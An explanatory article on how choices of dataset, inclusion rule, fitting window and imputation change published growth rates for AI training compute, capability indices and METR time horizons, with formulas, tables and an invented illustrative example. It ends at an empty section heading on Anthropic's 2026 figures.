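# How dataset choices change estimates of the pace of AI progress

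## How a trend in AI progress is estimated

Estimates of how fast AI is advancing are usually growth rates. A researcher lists AI models (trained AI systems such as GPT-5) by release date, records a number for each model's size or ability, and fits a line through the points. The slope of the line gives the growth rate. For example, training compute grows by a factor of 4.4 each year, or the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months. Forecasters then extend the line to guess when AI will reach a level they care about.

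Much of the data comes from two organizations. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a database of more than two thousand AI models, along with collections of test results. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests AI models on software and research tasks, and hires skilled people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Calculating a rate from such data takes little arithmetic. Most of the judgment lies in deciding which AI models to include and how to handle missing data, and different reasonable choices can give different rates.

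### Three kinds of data

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. Epoch AI fits one of its trends to 428 AI models published since 2010. The earliest, a vision network from the University of Montreal, took about 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than a trillion times as much. Compute is an input to training, so it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. It is still worth tracking because, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of growth rates, training with more compute and data has consistently led to better performance.

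Benchmark scores measure ability more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Once every new AI model scores near 100% on a benchmark, which often happens quickly, it is no longer useful for comparing them. To address this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Epoch AI set the ECI's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

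A time horizon describes an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. METR fits a curve of success against human time for each AI model, and uses it to predict the length of task at which the model will succeed half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is for people, not how long the AI model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. They found horizons ranging from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025.

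### From a table to a doubling time

Numbers that span a factor of a trillion are hopeless on an ordinary axis. Grok 4 would fill the chart and nearly everything before 2023 would lie flat along the bottom. Logarithms fix this by turning equal multiplications into equal steps. In base 2 each step of one is a doubling, so that 1, 2, 4, 8 becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, and a quantity that grows by the same factor every year traces a straight line:

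$$\log_2 y = a + bt$$

Here $y$ is the value, $t$ the release date in years, $a$ the height of the line at year zero and $b$ its slope in doublings a year. The usual way to place the line is ordinary least squares, which picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the squared vertical gaps between points and line add up to as little as possible. With $\bar t$ for the average release date, the slope comes out as

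$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)\,\log_2 y_i}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

Everything after that is a change of units. A slope of $b$ doublings a year is a doubling time of $12/b$ months and a yearly multiple of $m = 2^b$. To get from a yearly multiple to a doubling time $T$ in months:

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln m}$$

Growth of 4.4 times a year corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln 4.4, or 5.6 months. Epoch AI lets visitors view the same trend in training compute for the leading language models since 2020 in three units: growth of 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or a gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The unit affects how large a difference looks. Doubling times of 5.6 and 5.2 months seem almost the same, but after five years the slower rate has multiplied compute by about 1,650 and the faster one by about 3,100.

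Kwa and colleagues used the same method for time horizons, regressing the logarithm of the horizon on release date. They got a doubling time of 207 days, or about 3.4-fold growth a year. Horizons have since grown faster. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

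The ECI needs no logarithm, because its scale is already linear and its trend is measured in points per year. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still held, the 14 points per year that the dashboard reports for the leading AI models would mean the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

Drawing a straight line through the points on a logarithmic axis assumes an exponential trend. METR checked this assumption by comparing exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits for AI models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It did not adopt an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it saw no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, tiny differences in the data would drastically change the estimated ceiling.

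### An invented example

A made-up example with five AI models shows how much an estimated trend depends on the dataset. The models appear in years 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their values, counted in doublings above the first, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The values double once a year up to the fourth model, then three times between the fourth and the fifth.

| AI models in the fit | Slope (doublings a year) | Doubling time | Where the line stands in year 6 |
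|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.4 | 8.6 months | 256 times the first AI model |
| Without the last | 1 | 12 months | 64 times |
| From year 2 onward | 2 | 6 months | about 810 times |

Each of these rows reflects a defensible choice. The fifth AI model may be an outlier that should be excluded, or it may mark the start of a faster period, in which case including the early years understates the current pace. Five data points are too few to tell which. But the doubling time varies by a factor of two across the rows, and the forecasts for two years past the end of the data differ by a factor of almost thirteen.

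### Where the compiler chooses

Dropping the fifth AI model changes the inclusion rule, the test that decides what enters a dataset. Inclusion rules vary in practice. Epoch AI calls an AI model notable if it meets any one of several criteria, such as more than 5,000 citations or a high training cost. The definition of "frontier" varies more. In the documentation of Epoch AI's database, it means the top 10 by training compute at release, while the dashboard's fivefold trend follows the top 5. Inclusion rules also apply to benchmarks and tasks. METR skips some releases because it lacks the time to evaluate everything.

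Many developers do not publish their training compute, so a compiler can either leave out those AI models or estimate the missing values, which statisticians call imputation. Epoch AI estimates many of them from an AI model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run, and drops any AI model that still has no figure from the regression. It labels the values by confidence, with "Confident" meaning accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 30. A factor of 30 is almost five doublings, or about two years of growth at the dashboard's rate. METR has a similar problem with human times. Kwa and colleagues had recorded human times for 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for 21 more.

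The choice of fitting window, from start date to cutoff date, can also change the estimate substantially if the pace has changed. Epoch AI reports that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for AI models without that kind of training. A single line fitted to both groups would give a rate in between. Analysts can also easily change the inclusion rule along with the window without noticing. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.4 times a year covers notable AI models since 2010, while its estimate of 5 times a year covers top-5 language models since 2020, so the gap between them reflects both choices.

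Estimates of AI progress can also depend on how results are weighted and combined. METR's suite contains families of similar tasks, and Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate. When several people complete the same task, METR combines their times with a geometric mean. An arithmetic mean would have made the average task about 25% longer, according to METR's January note. For the ECI, Epoch AI fits all benchmarks and AI models jointly, so adding a benchmark can shift the score of an AI model whose results have not changed.

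Many of these choices have little effect on the estimated trend. Researchers can test whether a choice matters with a robustness check, in which they change that choice, rerun the analysis and compare the results. When Epoch AI redefined the frontier as the top 5, top 10 or top 15 AI models by compute, the slope hardly changed.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Whether a measurement error affects a trend depends on the kind of error. If every value in a dataset is too high by the same factor $k$, each point sits $\log_2 k$ too high on the logarithmic axis, so the line rises by that amount and its slope stays the same. This error in level makes statements about what a particular AI model can do today inaccurate, but it doesn't change the doubling time, and it moves a forecast date by only $\log_2 k$ doubling times. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 doubling times,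 which is a little under two years if the doubling time is 207 days and about one year if it is three and a half months. This is why Kwa and colleagues say that their forecast of AI agents doing days or weeks of human software work in under a decade would hold even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of 10.

METR's data seem to contain errors of this kind. If the suite includes tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every AI model's horizon goes up together, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by varying how the human times enter the calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

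Errors in the values distort the slope when their size changes with release date. The formula for $b$ weights each value in proportion to its distance from the average date. In the invented example, overstating the last AI model's value by one doubling therefore raises the slope from 1.4 to 1.6 and cuts the doubling time from 8.6 months to 7.5, while the same overstatement for the middle AI model leaves the slope unchanged.

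Kwa and colleagues probably encountered this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source software projects. Its annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer, and compared with the times METR's contractors needed, they underestimated most on the easiest tasks. Easy tasks largely determine the horizons of weaker, older AI models, so these underestimates lowered the left end of the trend line and made it steeper. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 AI models on METR's own tasks.

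METR's researchers disagree somewhat about how much to worry about tilt in its main trend. In the January note, Kwa argues that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, too wide a range for errors that grow with length to affect the doubling time much. This holds for a gradual error. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so if METR overstated the length of the longest tasks twofold relative to the shortest, and the error built up evenly in between, the slope would be off by about 8%. Kwa also reports an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. An error concentrated in those tasks would almost entirely affect the estimates for the newest AI models, and could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025 while barely changing the long-run trend.

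### What a confidence interval leaves out

Published trends usually come with an interval, which is narrower than the range of rates a reasonable person might arrive at. Epoch AI's regression gives growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2 (the 4.4 in the same page's headline falls inside it). The interval comes from the standard error of the slope, which depends on how many points there are and how widely they scatter around the line. Epoch AI says that the interval assumes its compute estimates are unbiased, and that other subsets of the data give somewhat different trends.

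METR uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in its doubling time. A computer draws a new task suite at random from the real one, with some tasks repeated and others missing, and recalculates the trend. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, resampling task families, then tasks, then individual runs. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days. This range shows how much the doubling time might have changed if METR had picked other tasks of the same sort. It doesn't account for errors in the recorded human times, and every draw uses the same AI models and start date.

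Resampling tasks also does not catch mistakes in the method. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a correction to one step of the curve fitting that lowered recent AI models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, which made the trend slightly less steep. Some analyses do include a few modelling choices in their uncertainty estimates. Kwa and colleagues varied the task weighting and some settings of the fit when they forecast the arrival of one-month horizons, but they attributed most of their uncertainty to factors this did not cover, such as future changes in the trend.

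The invented example shows that an interval can be badly misleading. With all five AI models, the standard 90% interval for the doubling time runs from about 6 to 14 months. Dropping the fifth model makes the estimate look perfectly certain, because the remaining four points lie exactly on a line, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value, 12 months. METR's figures show a milder form of the same problem. The doubling time of 143 days for AI models of 2024 falls well outside the interval of 166 to 240 days for the full period, though both come from the same tasks and the same paper.

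## Growth of training compute: which AI models are counted

In 2018, OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. In 2022, researchers using a larger dataset found a doubling time of about six months, or about fourfold growth a year. Both groups estimated the compute of individual AI models in much the same way, so the difference comes mainly from which models they counted and when their data ended.

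### From 3.4 months to about six

The estimate in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) is based on 15 AI models from 2012 to 2017. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. It gave no numerical threshold for "a lot". An appendix lists noteworthy results that needed only modest compute, but the fit excludes them. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore applies to the big training runs of the period.

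Between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, training compute rose by a factor of 300,000. That is 18 doublings in 61 months, so these two AI models alone imply a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the result of fitting the full dataset. The three newest AI models in the dataset all played games, and points at the end of a fitting window strongly affect the slope.

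OpenAI's trend in training compute stopped almost immediately, although OpenAI had thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer AI models to OpenAI's chart and found that training compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings at OpenAI's rate.

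*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) covers 123 "milestone" AI models from 1952 to 2022. A milestone had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Because importance is harder to assess for recent work, the researchers used their own judgement for models from 2020 onward. They excluded a few models with unusually little compute, and the 98 remaining since 2010 gave a doubling time of 5.6 months for training compute.

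To find out why their answer differed from OpenAI's, they refitted their own data over OpenAI's window. They also separated out a group of "large-scale" AI models, beginning with an early version of AlphaGo in late 2015. The doubling times, in months, were:

| Window | All AI models | Without large-scale | Large-scale only (from late 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
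| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

For the period OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues had 31 AI models, twice as many as OpenAI, and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so sample size explains very little of the gap between the two studies' estimates. They argue that either the longer window or the separation of large-scale AI models is enough to account for it. The window seems to matter more, because removing the large-scale group only takes the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, while adding four more years takes it to 5.7. Sampling noise may also have contributed, since the 95% interval around the 3.7-month estimate is 2.8 to 6.2 months.

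In the first column of the table, compute doubled every 3.7 months in the earlier period and every 4.5 months in the later one, yet a single line fitted to both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either. This can only happen if the later AI models start from a lower level than the earlier line had reached. The same thing happens without the large-scale group, so AlphaGo isn't the cause. Perhaps the compilers recorded more small AI models from the later years. The rate for each period also depends on where the analyst divides the data. When Sevilla and colleagues started from 2010 and divided the data at 2016 instead, they got doubling times of 5.3 months before the division and 6.7 months after it.

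They prefer the explanation that large companies began a separate series of very expensive runs in late 2015, using about a hundred times as much compute as the main trend, and that OpenAI had combined the two series. They point out that a single trend failed to predict what happened after 2017, and that companies' spending jumped. To define the large-scale group, they first picked AI models by eye, then found a threshold that reproduced their choice. On a logarithmic scale, it was 0.76 standard deviations above the average training compute of AI models from about the same date.

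When Sevilla and colleagues lowered the threshold for the large-scale group to 0.54, the group grew from 20 AI models to 32 and its doubling time rose from 10.3 months to 11.6, so the group's slower growth does not depend on the exact threshold. The test is weaker evidence that there were two separate trends, because a threshold can separate the highest points in any dataset. Sevilla and colleagues said that they were not confident in the distinction and that the large-scale group's slower growth might be noise.

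### Two Go-playing systems

Including AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master can raise or lower the estimated growth rate of training compute, depending on the period studied. AlphaGo Zero made the trend steeper in OpenAI's data because it came at the end of the period covered. In analyses that start around 2016 or 2018, both systems fall near the beginning and make the trend flatter.

In a May 2024 report, Epoch AI measured the effect of including the two systems in a dataset of AI models that were in the top 10 by training compute at release. Including them lowered the estimated growth after a 2018 breakpoint from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, which lengthened the doubling time from 5.8 to 7 months. Epoch AI preferred to exclude them because, unlike most modern AI models, they used most of their compute to simulate games that generated training data.

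Trends fitted only to record-setters, the AI models that used more compute than any before them, are even more sensitive to such outliers. Removing the two systems from the Sevilla and colleagues dataset raised the number of record-setters since 2016 from seven to nine, because later models had a lower record to beat. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months (interval 2.3 to 19.3) to 7.5 months.

Sources also disagree about how much compute the outlier, AlphaGo Zero, used. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's current list of notable AI models gives 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, more than 200 times less, possibly because it leaves out the simulated games. Both sources give the same value for AlexNet. On Epoch AI's figures, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months instead of the 3.3 months implied by OpenAI's figures.

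### What Epoch AI counts now

Sevilla and colleagues' dataset grew into Epoch AI's database, which now covers more than 3,700 AI models. Epoch AI sorts them into overlapping groups, and the rules for these groups have changed.

Epoch AI originally judged whether an AI model was "notable" by its citations, benchmark records, historical importance and use. The *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in early 2024, still set the citation threshold at 1,000. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, models could also qualify by costing more than a million dollars to develop. The current documentation raises the citation threshold to 5,000 and sets the cost threshold at a million dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. A model can also qualify by having more than a million monthly users, achieving a state-of-the-art result or being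 historically significant, or at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

The database's main page still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations. The documentation's changelog, whose last entry is from July 2025, does not mention the higher threshold. An outside analyst who wants to reproduce a trend in "notable" models therefore also needs to know when the data were downloaded.

The definition of "frontier" has changed more. Epoch AI at first kept the 2022 threshold of 0.76 standard deviations, then switched to the top 10 AI models by compute at release, saying that this was less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute. Its database page still used the top-10 rule earlier in 2026, but now uses a top-5 rule. Epoch AI reported in a footnote that, on the same data from 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 3.7 times a year under the standard-deviation rule and 5.3 times a year under the top-10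 rule. From the same starting point, compute would be six times as high after five years at the faster rate as at the slower one.

An AI model now counts as "large-scale" if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, whatever its release date. Some AI regulations use the same threshold, and a fixed threshold is convenient for counting how many AI models have crossed it, but it would be a poor rule for measuring growth. In 2020, an AI model had to be close to the record to qualify. In 2025, Grok 4 used 5,000 times the threshold, and many much smaller AI models also qualified. A trend line fitted to this group would start near the frontier and end well below it, so it would understate growth at the frontier.

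### The current figures side by side

The table shows Epoch AI's two best-known figures, for notable AI models and for frontier language models, alongside its figures for other sets of models and time periods.

| AI models counted | Fitting window | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, all fields | 2010 to 2025 | 4.4 times (regression: 4.7) | 4.3 to 5.2 | 5.6 months |
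| Top 10, all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, all fields | since 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.7 to 4.6 (80%) | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Top 5, language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 4 to 6 | 5.2 months |

The two best-known figures are compatible, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier language models, 4 to 6 times a year, contains both the 4.4 and the 4.7 for notable AI models. These figures therefore do not establish that training compute is growing faster at the frontier than in the rest of the field. After five years, growth at the top of the interval would yield more than seven times as much compute as growth at the bottom.

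The figure for notable language models, 9.5 times a year, is far from the rest. According to Epoch AI, language models started out small and caught up with the largest AI models in other fields around 2020. A growth rate measured from 2017 therefore includes this catching up as well as the growth of the frontier. Counting only the ten largest language models still gives growth of about tenfold a year over the full window, but the rate falls to 5 times a year after a breakpoint in mid-2020. The dashboard's 2020 start date leaves out most of the catch-up period.

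Narrower groups of models give more extreme and less certain estimates. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models appears to have grown by a factor of 10.9 a year, but this estimate is based on only five models and its interval runs from 4 to 63. For all of OpenAI's top models, the estimated factor was 5.3 a year.

Growth estimates also depend on when the data ends. If Epoch AI had stopped its data in June 2020, it would have found that training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable AI models and 6.9 times a year for the top 10. With four more years of data, the two estimates were closer together, at 4.1 and 5.3. A forecaster in 2020 could have started from GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and projected the training compute of the largest AI model in March 2023. The slower rate gives about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the faster one about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a more than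 eightfold difference after less than three years. GPT-4, which came out that month, fell between the two forecasts, at an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended summarizing recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year and using that as the baseline for forecasts.

### Why the number in a top-N rule hardly matters

Defining the frontier as the top 5 AI models rather than the top 10 makes little difference to the estimated growth of training compute. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 on data since 2010. The growth rate stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year, a narrower range than the uncertainty in any one of the fits. A later Epoch AI analysis of AI models since 2018 found similar growth rates for the top 5, top 10 and top 15. Moving the start year between 2017 and 2019 also had little effect in that analysis.

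The slope is stable because the rule ranks AI models by training compute, the same quantity that the trend measures. Going from the top 5 to the top 20 adds AI models with somewhat less compute in every year. If the added models always use about a third as much compute as the leaders, the average falls by the same factor at every date, so the line shifts down and keeps its slope. The slope would change only if the ratio of the leaders' compute to that of the runners-up changed over time. The slope also doesn't depend on how thoroughly the compilers search for small AI models, since those can't enter the top 10.

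Notability has no fixed relation to compute. Epoch AI's list contains FGN, an Earth-science model released in June 2025 and trained with 9.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and Grok 4, released four weeks later and trained with about 50,000 times as much. When AI models of such different sizes count equally, the average for a year depends on how many small ones the compilers found. Sevilla and colleagues considered what would happen if they added more little-cited papers, which tend to use less compute. Adding them evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But recent papers are easier to find than old ones, and adding small AI models mostly from the later years of a period would flatten the slope.

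Coverage of small AI models is far from complete. Epoch AI warns that at sizes well below the frontier, such as 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the total number of published AI models could easily be four times what it projects from the notable ones. The notability criteria also favour different AI models at different dates. Older papers have had more time to reach 5,000 citations, while the cost criterion mainly adds expensive recent AI models, which should make the fitted trend in training compute steeper.

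Varying N tests only one choice, however. Every version relies on the same largest training runs, and Epoch AI had to estimate the compute for some of them because the developers did not disclose it. Changing N barely affects the top-10 trend, but moving the end date from 2020 to 2024 lowered it from 6.9 times a year to 5.3.

### Chinese AI models and the search for a breakpoint

A stable worldwide trend can combine groups that grow at different rates. In an analysis of data from January 2025, Epoch AI separated AI models with at least one developer headquartered in China from all others. It used the full database because Chinese AI models had been less likely to be classified as notable. For each group, it took the running top 10 by training compute, then kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese AI models and 60 others. Taking the top 10 before filtering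 by type and date excludes most language models from the years before such models caught up with the frontier.

From late 2021, training compute grew 2.9 times a year for Chinese developers and 4.8 times a year for developers elsewhere. Epoch AI's dashboard shows growth of 5 times a year, which is close to the rate outside China but well above the rate for Chinese developers.

The 2.9 figure comes from a search for a breakpoint. Epoch AI tried every month as a possible break, fitting one line before it and one after, and compared the results with a single straight line. Allowing a break always makes the fit at least as good, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. When two options had nearly equal scores, it compared how well each predicted data left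 out of the fit, and if that was also close, it chose the simpler one. With this procedure, Epoch AI found a break in October 2021 for the Chinese group and none for the others.

Small changes to the procedure give different growth rates. If Epoch AI had chosen the fit with the lowest BIC, the Chinese trend would have jumped in April 2021 and then grown 3.5-fold a year, while the trend elsewhere would have changed slope in December 2019 and then grown 4.3-fold a year. Allowing segments of five AI models instead of ten also produces a late-2019 break outside China, followed by 4.4-fold annual growth. Including only the largest AI model at each date gives annual growth of 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere.

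Chinese growth is slower in every version, and that finding seems solid for this period, but the size of the difference is much less certain. If training compute grows by a factor of 2.9 a year for Chinese models and 4.8 for the others, the gap would widen by 66% a year and more than quadruple in three years. With factors of 3.5 and 4.3, it would widen by 23% a year and not quite double in three years. Chinese models would take about two years to reach the level the others had at the start of 2025 at the slower Chinese rate, and about a year and a half at the faster one.

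A breakpoint search, which estimates when a trend's growth rate changed, is least reliable when the last segment is short. In the 2024 report, Epoch AI allowed the growth rate of training compute for notable AI models to change once, and resampled the data a thousand times. The 90% interval for the date of the change ran from 2013 to 2023, and the interval for growth after the change ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. When the estimated change falls near the end of the data, a handful of AI models released over a few months determines the growth rate after it. Epoch AI kept a single straight line for notable AI models but said it could not rule out an acceleration.

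### Keeping only the confident estimates

Outside researchers make their own selections from the same database. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) computed doubling times for a wide range of AI statistics, using Epoch AI's data both in full and from 2010 onward. They then discarded estimates without Epoch AI's top reliability label, "Confident".

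The reported doubling time for the training compute of frontier AI models is 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months. The estimate is based on a fit to 47 models dated from September 2010 to August 2024. It is equivalent to growth of 4.8 times per year, which is within the range that Epoch AI recommends.

This is the only training-compute figure in O'Neill and colleagues' table, so readers cannot compare it with the results for the full period or for data of all confidence levels. They also kept only fits in which the line explained at least half of the variation, then chose 12 representative ones to publish. This filter favours statistics that look exponential. The training-compute line explains 98% of the variation, compared with 60% for Epoch AI's fit to notable AI models, but much of that closer fit comes from including only frontier AI models, because a rule based on compute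 has already removed the small ones.

The closest available comparison is Epoch AI's top-10 fit for 2010 to May 2024, which has no stated confidence filter. It gives growth of 5.3 times a year, or a doubling time of 5.0 months, about 6% shorter than the figure from "Confident" data alone. The two fits end only three months apart, but their AI models may differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

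## Training compute that developers do not disclose

Few of the largest recent AI models have the "Confident" label that O'Neill and colleagues required, because their developers seldom publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. It rates only nine of them as high-precision, and none of those comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no number and infers only that they reached that threshold. Calculated growth rates at the frontier therefore depend heavily on estimated compute, especially toward the end of the fitting window.

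### Counting operations and counting chips

If a developer has described an AI model's size and training data, a compiler can count the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its database documentation, explains the usual shortcut. Each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, or piece of text, that passes through. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes another four operations, for a total of six:

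$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, counting repeats. For networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ includes only the active ones.

The original transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has 213 million parameters. They trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The formula's estimate is too high mainly because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic.

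The range is much wider when both inputs are guesses. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised a guess about the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The new guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about a quarter as much. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a larger model trains on proportionally more tokens, so estimated compute rises with the square of model size.

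The second method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves. For large runs it is typically 30–50%, since chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI wrote that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilization of 0.3:

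$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25\times10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A utilization of 0.5 would raise the result to 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The number format matters more. For MedBERT, a model also trained on a V100, Epoch AI estimates that not knowing the format could change the answer by a factor of four. An error that large would lower the ImageGPT estimate to 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so the plausible range spans almost a factor of seven. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because it then doesn't have to guess the utilization.

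### Working backwards from test scores

Some developers disclose neither a model's size nor its training hardware. If it is a language model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

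Estimating undisclosed compute from a model's performance assumes that the model gets about as much performance from its compute as the models used to fit the curves. If its developer has found a more efficient way to train, the estimate will be too high. To limit this error, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also declined to impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later release, because algorithmic progress would probably inflate the estimate.

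To test the method, Epoch AI held out seven AI models with known training compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven were too high. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true compute. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above a legal threshold, while its true compute of 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is below it. Seven results are too few to establish a general bias, but overestimates are expected when efficiency is improving.

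Using imputed compute values to study how compute relates to benchmark scores is also circular, because the values are derived from those scores. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies.

### Dropping, keeping or weighting uncertain entries

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the factors of 3, 10 and 30 that define its confidence labels have represented 90% intervals since June 2024, so about one value in ten should fall outside them. An estimate remains "Confident" if utilization is the only unknown, because utilization usually falls within a narrow range.

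Each entry has one confidence label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, and the most uncertain of the three determines the label. An AI model with well-documented compute can therefore have a low-confidence label because the size of its training dataset is unknown. An analyst who keeps only "Confident" entries to get reliable compute figures will also drop some reliable ones.

The larger problem with dropping entries is that disclosure isn't random. Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a high-precision filter leaves only models from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection and three Chinese developers. The fitted line then describes companies that publish details, and it will be too steep or too flat if their compute has grown faster or slower than that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The "Confident" fit and Epoch AI's top-10 fit in the last section differ only slightly, which is mildly reassuring,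 but both end in 2024.

Keeping every estimate avoids this problem. Random errors don't bias the slope, and the usual confidence interval already allows for them because they add to the scatter around the line. Errors in the same direction are more dangerous because they can move the line without adding scatter.

One compromise is to weight each point in inverse proportion to its variance. If the estimation error described by the labels were the only source of scatter, a "Confident" entry would count about ten times as much as a "Speculative" one. But AI models also differ in how much compute they used. If that real variation has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the ratio falls to 1.7, and weighting has little effect. Among frontier AI models, where the real variation might be 0.3 orders of magnitude, the ratio is more than five, and companies that disclose their compute have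 more influence on the weighted line. Weighting also can't correct a bias that the estimates share.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

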